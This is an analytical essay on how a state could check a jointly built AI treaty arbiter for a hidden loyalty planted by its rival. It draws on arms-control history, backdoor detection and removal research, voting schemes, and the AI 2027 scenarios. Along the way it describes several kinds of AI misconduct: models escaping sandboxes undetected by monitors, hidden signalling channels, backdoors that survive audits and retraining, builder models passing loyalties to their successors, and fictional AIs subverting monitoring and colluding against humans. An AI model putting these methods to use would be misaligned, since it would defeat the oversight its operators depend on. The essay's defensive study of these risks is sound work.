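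AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. An arbiter's only action may be a ruling, so this kind of monitor would have very little to check.

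### Would A's loyalty resemble the test models?

Nearly all these success rates come from models that researchers made for testing, usually by briefly fine-tuning a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, so the behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed more gradually. A could spread its influence over months of training, then privately test the loyalty against every published tool and refine it.

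Many test models also misbehave more openly than A's arbiter would. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch an overt saboteur, but A wants its arbiter to favor it only slightly, in close cases.

B might do better than the published audits. AuditBench's agent was a small model with a limited budget, while a state could use stronger models and human experts for months. B also has the training data and a short list of suspects. And if joint construction had worked as planned, A would have had to plant its loyalty through cases that B had read, without a private copy of the arbiter to refine it on.

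Test models can also contain faults that nobody planned. Sheshadri's team scanned 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that some models sometimes went on to write the user's next message. The cause was an error in about 11% of one set of training examples. The team corrected it and repeated the affected experiments. B's auditors would probably find similar faults in the arbiter. Each would need an explanation, and A could use the precedent to pass off a real loyalty as another mistake in the data.

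### What a clean audit is worth

How much a clean result should reassure B depends on how often the audit would have caught a loyalty if there was one. Call that rate s, and let p be B's estimate, before the audit, of the chance that A planted something. Ignoring false alarms, the chance after a clean audit is

p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ps).

Suppose p is 10%. With the 58% success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean audit would lower p to about 4.5%. With the 22% average for the hardest models, it would lower p only to about 8%. A clean audit is therefore some evidence of absence, but weak evidence if A's loyalty is hard to detect. If A used one of the constructions that cryptographers have proved undetectable, the success rate s would be close to zero for the tests those proofs cover.

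Repeating the audit may not help much, because success in AuditBench depended largely on what the model was hiding. Using ordinary conversation, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. If each run had an independent 22% chance of success, ten runs would find the loyalty 92% of the time. If the method can't detect A's loyalty, all ten would miss it, so B would gain more from ten different methods.

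B could estimate s for the arbiter itself instead of borrowing it from other models. Engineers from neutral states could plant known loyalties in copies of the arbiter at the shared site, then give B's auditors a mix of altered and unaltered copies without saying which were which. These engineers would know the model less well than A's, but A would have a reason to plant only loyalties that were easy to find. If the auditors caught 20 out of 20 planted loyalties, B could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of loyalties of that kind. A clean audit of the real arbiter would then lower a 10% suspicion to about 1.5% or less. The estimate would hold only if A's method resembled those the neutral engineers had tried. Both states would also have to make sure that every altered copy was destroyed afterwards.

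## How have rival states handled treaty equipment they did not trust?

Arms-control engineers have faced a problem like B's since the 1970s. A treaty may need a device to count missiles or examine warheads, and either state might have rigged it. The United States and Russia designed such a device together, but no two states are known to have relied on one to check real warheads.

### A hidden message in a signature

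In 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were occupied. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) explains that sensors would have reported on each silo in digitally signed messages that the Americans could not forge. Gustavus Simmons was a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts for American nuclear weapons.

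According to ScienceBlogs (2018), which retells Simmons's account, the Soviets would have built the part of each sensor that produced the signatures. The experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was responsible only for the hardware. Simmons saw that the Soviet part could hide extra information in its signatures, including the missiles' locations.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a simple version of the trick. Suppose every message has two valid encrypted forms. The Americans decrypt whichever one the sensor sends, read "missile", and find nothing else in it. But the Soviets can tell which form the sensor used, and they read the first as 0 and the second as 1, so each message carries one hidden bit. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024.

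Later signature schemes left more room. In one of them, the signer picks a new random number r for each message m and calculates two numbers, x and y, that satisfy

m = u × x + r × y,

where u is the signer's secret key and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed number. Anyone can check the signature without learning u or r. But an accomplice who has u can solve the equation for r, so the signer can use a hidden message in place of the random number. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. (The subliminal learning described earlier is a different effect.)

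The National Security Agency thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice, and Simmons says the government dropped the plan because of its cost. Some of the history is uncertain because Simmons wrote it down 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. A reader of ScienceBlogs suspects that he confused the Minuteman with another missile. Simmons published working examples of the channel, so there is no doubt that it exists.

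The work was secret at first, so in 1983 Simmons presented it as a puzzle about two prisoners planning an escape in letters that a warden reads. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call this a ruse to interest academics in the problem, and it succeeded. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the warden, here the host country, alter each message in transit using its own random numbers. This destroys anything hidden in the sender's choices, but the receiver can still confirm who sent the message. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway similarly overwrites the free fields in network traffic.

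An arbiter can word the same ruling in many ways, and A could use the choice of wording to extract B's secrets. The states could keep the full reasoning at the shared site and release only a verdict and one of eight standard reasons. That is 4 bits per ruling, so 1,000 rulings a year could leak at most 500 bytes, compared with the 125 kilobytes estimated earlier for rulings of 10,000 tokens. B should also have the design reviewed by people who did not work on it, since an outsider found the flaw in the missile plan.

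### Two fears about one detector

Inspecting warheads is harder than counting missiles. Before a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to confirm that it is not a dummy. Measuring its radiation can confirm this, but would also reveal how the weapon is built. Engineers therefore designed information barriers, sealed devices that process the measurements and show the inspector only a green or red light.

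Both sides then have to trust the device, but for different reasons. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that the host must be sure the device leaks no secrets, while the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch and that the light reflects a real measurement. Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, controls the room and builds the machine can make one "that always gives you a green light".

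It is hard to satisfy one side without alarming the other. An inspector wants to take the device apart after using it, but by then it may contain secret data. A and B have the same conflict over the arbiter, which will read each state's secret files and must rule on them honestly.

### A device that former enemies designed together

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the initiative, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the partners decided not to try to prove that an object came from a warhead, because this would have raised far greater security concerns. Their device would make three simpler checks: whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was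 weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

American, Russian and IAEA experts together wrote the specifications for a machine to verify classified plutonium. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design, which had as little software as possible, no hard drive, and programs stored in read-only memory. It would have an open mode, which showed all the data from harmless test samples, and a secure mode, which showed only indicator lights. The Americans built two prototypes and spent a long time tracing faults that appeared only in secure mode, where they could see no diagnostic information.

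A Russian weapons laboratory built the final device, called AVNG, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. A rigged device might measure correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode. To prevent this, the designers used one computer to control the mode and another to measure, and the measuring computer received no signal showing which mode was on. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) adds that data could pass only from the measuring computer to the other one.

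The observers had to sit in a conference room outside the secure area and watch the measurements on video afterwards. To check that the recording was genuine, they telephoned the operators during the tests and asked them to smile and wave. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video. They chose which plutonium sample the operators measured next. Thron and colleagues conclude that measures like these add confidence but generally cannot provide certainty.

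B could copy the two-computer idea by sending the arbiter unmarked test cases and real cases through the same channel. The arbiter might still tell them apart by their content, as it could with the name-swapped files. AVNG had a milder form of this weakness. Langner and colleagues warned that the test samples might be quite unlike the secret objects, so a rigged program could in principle have distinguished them by their radiation.

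Luke (2010) concludes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design a measuring system together, but only with a great deal of work and a narrowly defined problem. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, and Luke thought they should have communicated even more. They began in December 1997 and took more than 11 years to demonstrate a working device that tested plutonium for three yes-or-no properties, partly because of staff turnover, budgets and politics. An arbiter would have to resolve far more complicated questions, and the technology under treaty might change several times in 11 years.

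The Trilateral Initiative had ended long before the demonstration. By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to a model verification agreement. But both countries had new governments, which decided, as Shea later put it, to "call it a success, and walk away". They left open two questions that A and B would also face: how an inspector could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, and what should happen after an unexplained reading.

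### Britain and Norway

In 2007, Britain and Norway began a similar project to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in inspections. Norwegian experts had reviewed earlier British work and warned that such countries might distrust even a sound information barrier if they had not helped develop it. They recommended simple, familiar technology.

The two countries agreed on a design, and each built a prototype from cheap commercial parts. The first version detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium. A later one measured the ratio between two forms of plutonium. Inspectors could ask the host to replace modules at any time and could examine the ones removed. After use, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the data.

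In 2008 and 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling a mock bomb. They swapped roles to avoid spreading secrets, so Norway played the nuclear power and British experts played the inspectors. Nobody tried to cheat, which limits what the exercise can show about B's problem. The two countries are also allies, and neither had much reason to think the other had rigged its prototype.

### Choosing among identical units

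The Trilateral Initiative's working group considered two ways to check equipment for tampering. The IAEA could build the equipment and let the states review it, but a review might take 18 months. The group preferred to have the states build several identical copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and seal the others.

Suppose the host builds ten units, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 90% chance that they will take it apart. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors are certain to take apart at least one. No unit has to be both taken apart and used, so the host never has to accept a device that the inspectors have already opened.

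Random selection works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged unit. If they can't, the host can rig all ten. It therefore helps with checking the arbiter's chips, within the limits described earlier, but helps little with checking its weights. B can already take apart an exact copy of the weights and still use the original, but it has difficulty understanding what it finds.

Random choice is more useful in testing. Like the observers who picked the next plutonium sample, B should choose its test cases late, once the weights are final.

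### Processors too old to have been rigged

By 2019, after almost 30 years of research, no information barrier had gained wide acceptance. Kütt and Glaser blamed a lack of trust in the electronics and built a new one around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions.

They give two reasons to trust a chip as old as the 6502. It has so little computing power that hiding a program in it would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that somebody in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat a warhead detector not yet designed, and that nobody has noticed the flaw since. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so experts know what a genuine one should contain.

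The Apple was powerful enough because the task was simple. It sorted the radiation from an object into 12 energy bands and compared the counts with those from a trusted reference object:

difference = sum over the bands of (measured count − reference count)² ÷ reference count.

If the result was below an agreed limit, the object passed. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and another 150 with a weak caesium source added, and the two sets of results were clearly distinct. Each measurement took two to three minutes. They did not test the device on a warhead. Inspectors would also still need to check that a chip was a genuine 6502 and not a modern imitation, and Kütt and Glaser suggest X-raying it or confirming its age.

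Nothing comparable exists for AI training because training takes too much computation. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training an arbiter with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. The 6502's current manufacturer estimates that as many as ten billion of the chips may have been made. If all of them worked together, and each completed one operation per cycle at a million cycles a second, training would take almost 30 years. But a 6502 typically needs over a hundred cycles for one multiplication, so the job would take thousands of years.

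Running the finished arbiter takes much less computation. Producing 1,000 rulings of 10,000 tokens each takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, not counting reading the case files. One Nvidia P100, a data-centre chip from 2016, could in theory do this in just over a day, though the states would need a dozen or more to hold the weights. Kütt and Glaser's second reason would mostly apply to a chip that old, apart from the risk of a programmable trojan. Their first reason would not apply, because no inspector could account for all of a P100's roughly 15 billion transistors.

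The same principle might help with pretraining data. If the states pretrained the arbiter only on text that both had archived before anyone proposed building it, A could not have written any of that text to poison the arbiter. The text might still favour A by accident, and the arbiter would have no information about recent events unless the states added it in post-training, where poisoning is possible again.

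### A bugged building and a rigged cipher machine

In 1979, Soviet workers began building a new US embassy in Moscow. Under the two governments' agreement, they made many of the concrete parts at Soviet sites, without American supervision. American inspectors later X-rayed the structure and found listening devices cast into it. The United States stopped the work in August 1985, by which time the Soviets could have been planting devices for six years.

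In December 1991, the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador drawings of the bugging system. American officials could not be sure that the drawings were complete. The United States eventually replaced the top floors, using its own materials and American workers with security clearances, and the building opened in 2000. B might face a similar doubt if A confessed to planting a loyalty, because B could not tell whether A had left others out. The safest response would be to go back to a checkpoint from before A could have interfered.

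The second betrayal lasted much longer. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which chose it partly because Switzerland was neutral. From 1970, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned the company. They arranged for many of its machines to use encryption weak enough for American codebreakers to break. They wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that would look like honest mistakes if a customer found them.

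Some customers became suspicious. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for about nine months. He knew nothing about the operation, and Iran soon resumed buying the machines. Newspapers published allegations in the 1990s, which the company denied. The allegations were not fully confirmed until February 2020, when The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on a leaked internal CIA history. By then the BND had been out of the company for more than 25 years, and the CIA had ended its ownership two years earlier.

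An inspection exposed the embassy bugs, but the Crypto AG operation survived decades of use by customers who could test their own machines. Whistleblowers and leaked documents therefore look important for B, though B might have to wait a long time for either. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they distrusted its Western connections, and refusing the supplier protected them better than testing protected its customers. A neutral state that supplied the arbiter's chips or held a third key could be secretly working for another party, as Crypto AG was, so B would have to check who was behind it. Other betrayals may have gone undiscovered, so these two cases do not show how often inspection succeeds.

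### How far the comparison goes

States have accepted intrusive inspection when it served them. For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the states used their own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with more parties were about ten times as likely to use inspectors from an international body, whose findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. If A and B invited neutral states to join the project, a shared inspectorate would have plenty of precedent.

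AI inspections might be difficult to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the 1997 rules for chemical weapons still largely work.

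A and B could follow the engineers' preference and jointly design simple devices to go around the arbiter, such as those that hash files and guard the cables. But they can't make the arbiter itself simple. A small team can learn what each of the 4,237 transistors in a 6502 processor is for. Looking at each of 100 billion weights for one second would take about 3,200 years, and most of the weights would have no separate purpose to discover.

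The warhead detectors could also be checked against a known answer. A laboratory can certify the ratio of two plutonium isotopes in a sample, and if a detector gets it wrong, both sides can see that it is faulty. B can test the arbiter the same way on clear cases, but A wants to influence the close ones, where honest judges might disagree and no one can certify the right ruling.

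## Could the arbiter be designed so that a planted loyalty does little harm?

If B can't rule out a hidden loyalty, it may still be able to limit the harm. It could try the two remedies Shulman mentioned in his 80,000 Hours interview, a majority vote among systems and further training. A and B could also give the arbiter less power.

### Voting among three judges

Suppose three separate teams each build an AI judge, and the majority decides every case. Let c be the chance that any one judge secretly favours A. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least two judges favour A is

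3c²(1 − c) + c³ = 3c² − 2c³.

With three judges, a 10% risk for each becomes a 2.8% risk for the majority. With five, the majority's risk is about 0.9%. Voting increases the risk if c, the risk for each judge, is above one half, but B would be very unlikely to sign a treaty on those terms.

One loyal judge on a panel of three could still do some harm. The two honest judges outvote it in plain cases, so its vote matters only in close cases where they disagree. If each honest judge decides close cases for A half the time, independently, they disagree in half of them. A loyal judge that votes for A 60% of the time then raises A's share from 50% to 55%, so A wins 27 or 28 of the year's 50 close cases, instead of the 30 it would win if the loyal judge decided alone. B can also compare the judges' votes, and if one judge often votes for A when the other two don't, B knows which one to examine.

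Programmers proposed a similar scheme, N-version programming, in 1978. Separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. Its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to try it again. Three large training runs would still be expensive.

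### When the judges share a weakness

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

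Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But as many as eight sometimes failed on the same input. If programs this reliable failed independently, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million cases would be less than one in a billion. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately.

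The students' errors were accidental, but A could create shared errors on purpose. If all three judges train on A's 5,000 cases, one set of poisoned cases can reach all of them. Even if each team writes its own cases, the teams might still collect the same public text or buy chips from the same factory. Starting from different base models isn't enough either, because Draganov and colleagues passed a preference from one model to an unrelated one through harmless-looking answers.

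If half of each judge's 10% risk comes from something that affects all three together, the risk for the majority is about 5.8%, roughly twice what the formula gives. If the whole risk is shared, voting doesn't reduce it.

B would struggle to measure how much risk the judges share. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A loyalty that affects one ruling in twenty years would be just as hard to study by experiment.

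### Who builds the third judge?

The obvious arrangement is for A to build one judge, B another, and a neutral state the third. Everyone would expect A's judge to lean towards A and B's towards B. The neutral judge would decide every case on which the other two disagreed, so B's protection would depend almost entirely on that judge being impartial. If there is a 10% chance that it secretly favours A, B's risk is back to about 10%. Both states would also have a strong reason to bribe or infiltrate the neutral builder, which might be an easier target than the other's laboratories.

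Using several neutral builders would help. Suppose five of them each supply a judge, and a joint coin flip picks three after both sides have filed their evidence. A never has a majority on the panel if it controls one judge, and has one 30% of the time if it controls two. But few organisations can train a leading model, and most of them depend on the same chip suppliers.

Instead of using a neutral judge, A and B could act only when their own two judges agree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in the Gothenburg area that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnected computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could land by backup procedures. A train can wait safely at a red signal, but a treaty dispute has no neutral default. If disagreement leads to no penalty, A can escape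 punishment by building a judge that never finds against it. If it does lead to a penalty, either state can punish the other just by accusing it.

### Cleaning a model without finding the loyalty

Further training is the simplest way to try to remove a loyalty that nobody has found, although the backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents survived it. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared several removal methods on two models with 4 billion weights each. They tried six backdoors on each model and measured how often the trigger still worked afterwards.

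| Method | Must know the trigger? | Still works, Gemma 3 | Still works, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Training on clean examples | No | 69% | 65% |
| CROW: training that keeps activity similar from layer to layer | No | 5% | 63% |
| BD-VAX: suppressing suspicious components, then training | No | 38% | 28% |
| Training on clean examples with the trigger added | Yes | 29% | 30% |
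| NEEDLE: editing out the trigger's internal signal | Yes | 2% | 5% |

These averages cover very uneven results. Clean training removed some backdoors and left others almost untouched, and B wouldn't know which kind it had. CROW worked well on Gemma, but it cut the model's performance on standard tests by about 15% and made it give harmful answers more often. NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, did little damage to the model, but it requires knowing the trigger, and B doesn't know A's.

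Most of the methods had particular trouble with a backdoor that made the model refuse a request. The model also has to refuse some requests for good reasons, so a method that suppresses refusals too broadly makes it less safe. A loyalty that produces "no breach" might be similarly hard to remove, because an honest arbiter must often give that verdict.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a more promising approach. They tested models of up to 8 billion weights, each with several backdoors that made it do things like switch to French or write in capitals. Training a model to ignore one trigger often disabled some of the other backdoors too. For example, removing the switch to German also removed the switch to French, while the same amount of clean training removed nothing. They suggest that a defender could plant and then remove its own backdoor,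 in the hope of disabling an attacker's unknown one.

B could propose this to A as an openly agreed step, but it might not work on the arbiter. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived when other types were removed, and the arbiter's "no breach" is also a fixed phrase. The triggers were all strings of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. But the loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* was triggered by a kind of situation. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use their findings to design backdoors that resist this treatment.

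Pruning deletes parts of the network that appear harmful or unnecessary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) favours it over fine-tuning, which generally leaves some of the backdoor behind, but notes that recent pruning methods for language models mostly target older systems that only sort text into categories. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), one pruning method cut a backdoor's success rate from 84% to 44% on one model. On the other four models it didn't help or made things worse, in one case raising the success rate from 94% to 100%. B might still want to delete the arbiter's dormant neurons, since the Lazarus edits used such neurons, but A could plant the loyalty in active ones instead.

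### A proof that works for simple tasks

Shafi Goldwasser helped prove in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, and later worked on removing backdoors without first detecting them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose it gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add x and y, B picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and then asks for the sum of the two answers:

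(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y.

Even if the program is wrong about x + y itself, it will probably be right about these other questions. The three answers are all correct about 61% of the time. B repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly right.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. Suppose A submits an input x* that might contain a trigger. B never shows x* to the model. It chooses two random inputs on a straight line from x*, at distances t₁ and t₂, and works back from the model's answers:

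estimate for x* = (t₂ × answer 1 − t₁ × answer 2) ÷ (t₂ − t₁).

B repeats this several times and takes the median. B has to draw the two inputs from a distribution chosen so that each looks like an ordinary random input and the model probably answers it correctly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of this work when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a yes-or-no function that a few simple patterns dominate, such as a shallow decision tree. The proofs assume a known distribution of inputs, usually uniform. They require only that the planter's model be accurate on average, which B can test, regardless of how it was built. But small errors can grow. The basic linear method multiplies the allowed error by 20 times the number of input variables, and for polynomials the allowed error grows much faster.

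They also show that no such method can work for every task. If the answers follow no pattern, B can't use the model's answers to other questions to work out the one it cares about, and might as well train a new model. The proofs don't cover language models. B might be able to protect a simple part of the arbiter's work, such as estimating the number of active chips from electricity readings, but deciding whether to believe an inspector is a different kind of task, for which nobody has a formula.

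B could reword A's filing many times and take the majority verdict, which would defeat triggers that depend on exact text, such as a hidden digital signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a planter can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near a chosen one. A loyalty that responds to the meaning of a case should also survive any faithful rewording.

### Giving the arbiter less to decide

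Since none of these methods reliably removes a loyalty from a language model, B might do better to give the arbiter fewer chances to act on one. An ordinary program, short enough for both states to read, could compare chip counts with the cap and calculate payments. The arbiter would then judge only disputed evidence.

Each state could also recheck every ruling with its own model. The arbiter's reasoning would stay inside the shared site and cite evidence for each step. Even if the arbiter had invented its reasons to fit a verdict, B's model could check whether the evidence supported them. If the losing state's model disagreed with the ruling, that state could appeal to a panel of human judges. A wouldn't have to trust B's model, because that model could only send a case to the panel.

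Appeals to the panel could remove the tilt toward A in the earlier example. Of the year's 50 close cases, the loyal arbiter decides 30 for A and 20 for B. Suppose both states appeal every close case they lose, and the panel decides half of the appeals each way. A keeps 15 of its 30 wins and recovers 10 of its 20 losses, for a total of 25, the same as under an honest arbiter. But the panel would then decide every close case, about one a week, and the arbiter would settle only the other 950, in which any competent model should reach the same verdict.

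A state could abuse the system by also appealing clear cases, so the treaty might set a fee for failed appeals. The panel could also be biased, though states have far more experience choosing human judges than inspecting AI models. *Treaty-Following AI* considers a similar role for arbitral bodies, which would help settle how AI agents should interpret a treaty.

The treaty could also limit what a ruling does before anyone has time to challenge it. The arbiter might have to hold a payment for 60 days, or be allowed to suspend work at a data centre but not to destroy anything. A cap on each payment would limit B's losses further. Without appeals, B would need about three years to have a good chance of noticing the tilt, and A would win about 15 extra rulings in that time. If each ruling could move at most $10 million, B would lose up to about $150 million.

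### The cost of a weak enforcer

The same limits would protect A if it really broke the treaty. If A cares only about money, a penalty deters it only if

penalty > gain from cheating ÷ chance of being penalised.

Suppose secret data centres would be worth $2 billion to A, and the arbiter would catch and penalise them half the time. The penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter A, so a penalty capped at $10 million would be almost useless. But if B faces the same penalties, an arbiter that can take $4 billion from A can also take it from B in one false ruling. An arbiter loyal to A might also never penalise A, in which case no penalty would be large enough to deter A.

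The states could require the human panel to approve any large penalty. That would protect B from a single false ruling, but it would delay enforcement. If a few months of cheating could give A a lasting lead in AI, a penalty that arrived after a year of appeals might not matter to it. In the most limited design, the arbiter would only report breaches and leave the states to respond. Its reports might still be useful to B, but B would have to enforce the treaty itself, and it might not be able to do that if A were much stronger.

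## What changes when AI systems do the building and the checking?

If A and B built their arbiter now, AI systems would write most of the code, produce much of the training data and carry out many of the checks. Anthropic reported in a filing ahead of its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution. The filing also lists tasks that matter more to B. Claude helps generate and process training data, reviews code, and takes part in evaluations and safety audits, as part of a cycle in which each version helps build the next.

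Research is less automated than coding. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks and had Claude models rate how much of each the AI did. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general request while people supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic between August and October. Globaia reports that METR found AI was speeding up research considerably but could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

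### Two AIs design a treaty successor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines how joint construction might fail once AI systems do the designing. In one ending, a fictional American company has a superhuman AI called Agent-5. Its predecessor, Agent-4, has secretly made it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's written rules. The leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, also has goals its makers didn't intend. In 2028, DeepCent-2 recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do itself, and the two agree to support each other against humans.

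Each AI then urges its own country to arm against the other. By 2029 both countries want a way out, and the AIs propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, which would want America and China to flourish. The two AIs design it and its hardware together. International monitors watch as America replaces the chips that run Agent-5, and China follows a similar procedure. But Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

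The monitors may have done their job perfectly, but they could confirm only that the new system had replaced the old ones, not what it would do. For that, each country in effect relied on its own AI to catch any trick by the other country's AI. This worked in a sense, since Consensus-1 favours neither country, but it gave no protection against a flaw that served both AIs' goals.

This was possible because neither country had known what its own AI was trying to achieve. Older models were supposed to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-5 had subverted the monitoring, and officials almost always accepted its recommendations. A and B could have the same problem without any superhuman AI. If a third state had planted a loyalty to itself in both sides' coding models, the models might approve each other's work while the arbiter became loyal to that state.

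The scenario shows that B can't treat approval from two models as two independent checks unless it has some reason to think they aren't cooperating. It isn't evidence that such collusion is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork, and it depends on two very capable AIs having hidden goals and a private way to bargain.

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a jointly designed successor AI could be a good way to enforce a treaty if developers first learned to align superhuman AIs reliably. An AI that could follow a company's written rules could follow a treaty instead. The states would then replace their old systems gradually, each watching the other. If one state backed out when the swap was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeyed the treaty, as well as all of its rival's. Hiding a data centre would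 also be risky, because the treaty systems would help find it.

This argument assumes that the successor is honest, which is what B is trying to establish. If the successor secretly favoured A, the gradual swap would work against B. By the 30% stage, B would have given that share of its infrastructure to a system working for A, while A's converted infrastructure would still serve A.

### How a builder model could pass on a loyalty

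Another appendix to *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a few people at an AI company make its models secretly loyal to them, then ask those models to build the same loyalty into the next generation. Each generation repeats this until secretly loyal systems are in use everywhere.

State A might not need to hide a loyalty in its own models, because B would expect them to serve A, just as B's serve B. The danger begins when one of those models helps build the arbiter. It could write training cases that lean slightly towards A, favour A when grading the arbiter's practice rulings, or overlook a fault when reviewing code. In the experiments on hidden signals in training data, one model passed preferences to another through harmless-looking answers without trying to. A capable model that was trying to pass on a loyalty could test the model it had built and start again if the loyalty was missing.

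This could make a large difference over several generations. If a loyalty has an 80% chance of passing from each model to the next, the chance that it survives five generations is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

If each builder can make three independent attempts and tell when one has worked, its chance of success rises from 80% to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and the loyalty's chance of surviving five generations rises to about 96%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that B shouldn't count on a loyalty fading as one model replaces another.

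B would also find an inherited loyalty hard to trace. A could train the builder model at home before the joint project began, so every log and hash commitment from the shared site would be genuine. A's engineers at the site might know nothing about the loyalty, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor in much the same way. Wheeler's remedy for compilers doesn't work for builder models, because two honest ones given the same specification would write different code and cases, so B couldn't conclude anything from a mismatch.

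B's simplest precaution is to treat everything A's models produce as if A's engineers had written it, and not to let those models grade or audit the arbiter. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee in charge of the AI lets all its members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of every exchange with the models, so that no member can secretly get help plotting against the rest. The same rule might help A and B at the shared site, but the logs wouldn't include anything A had taught its models at its own facilities.

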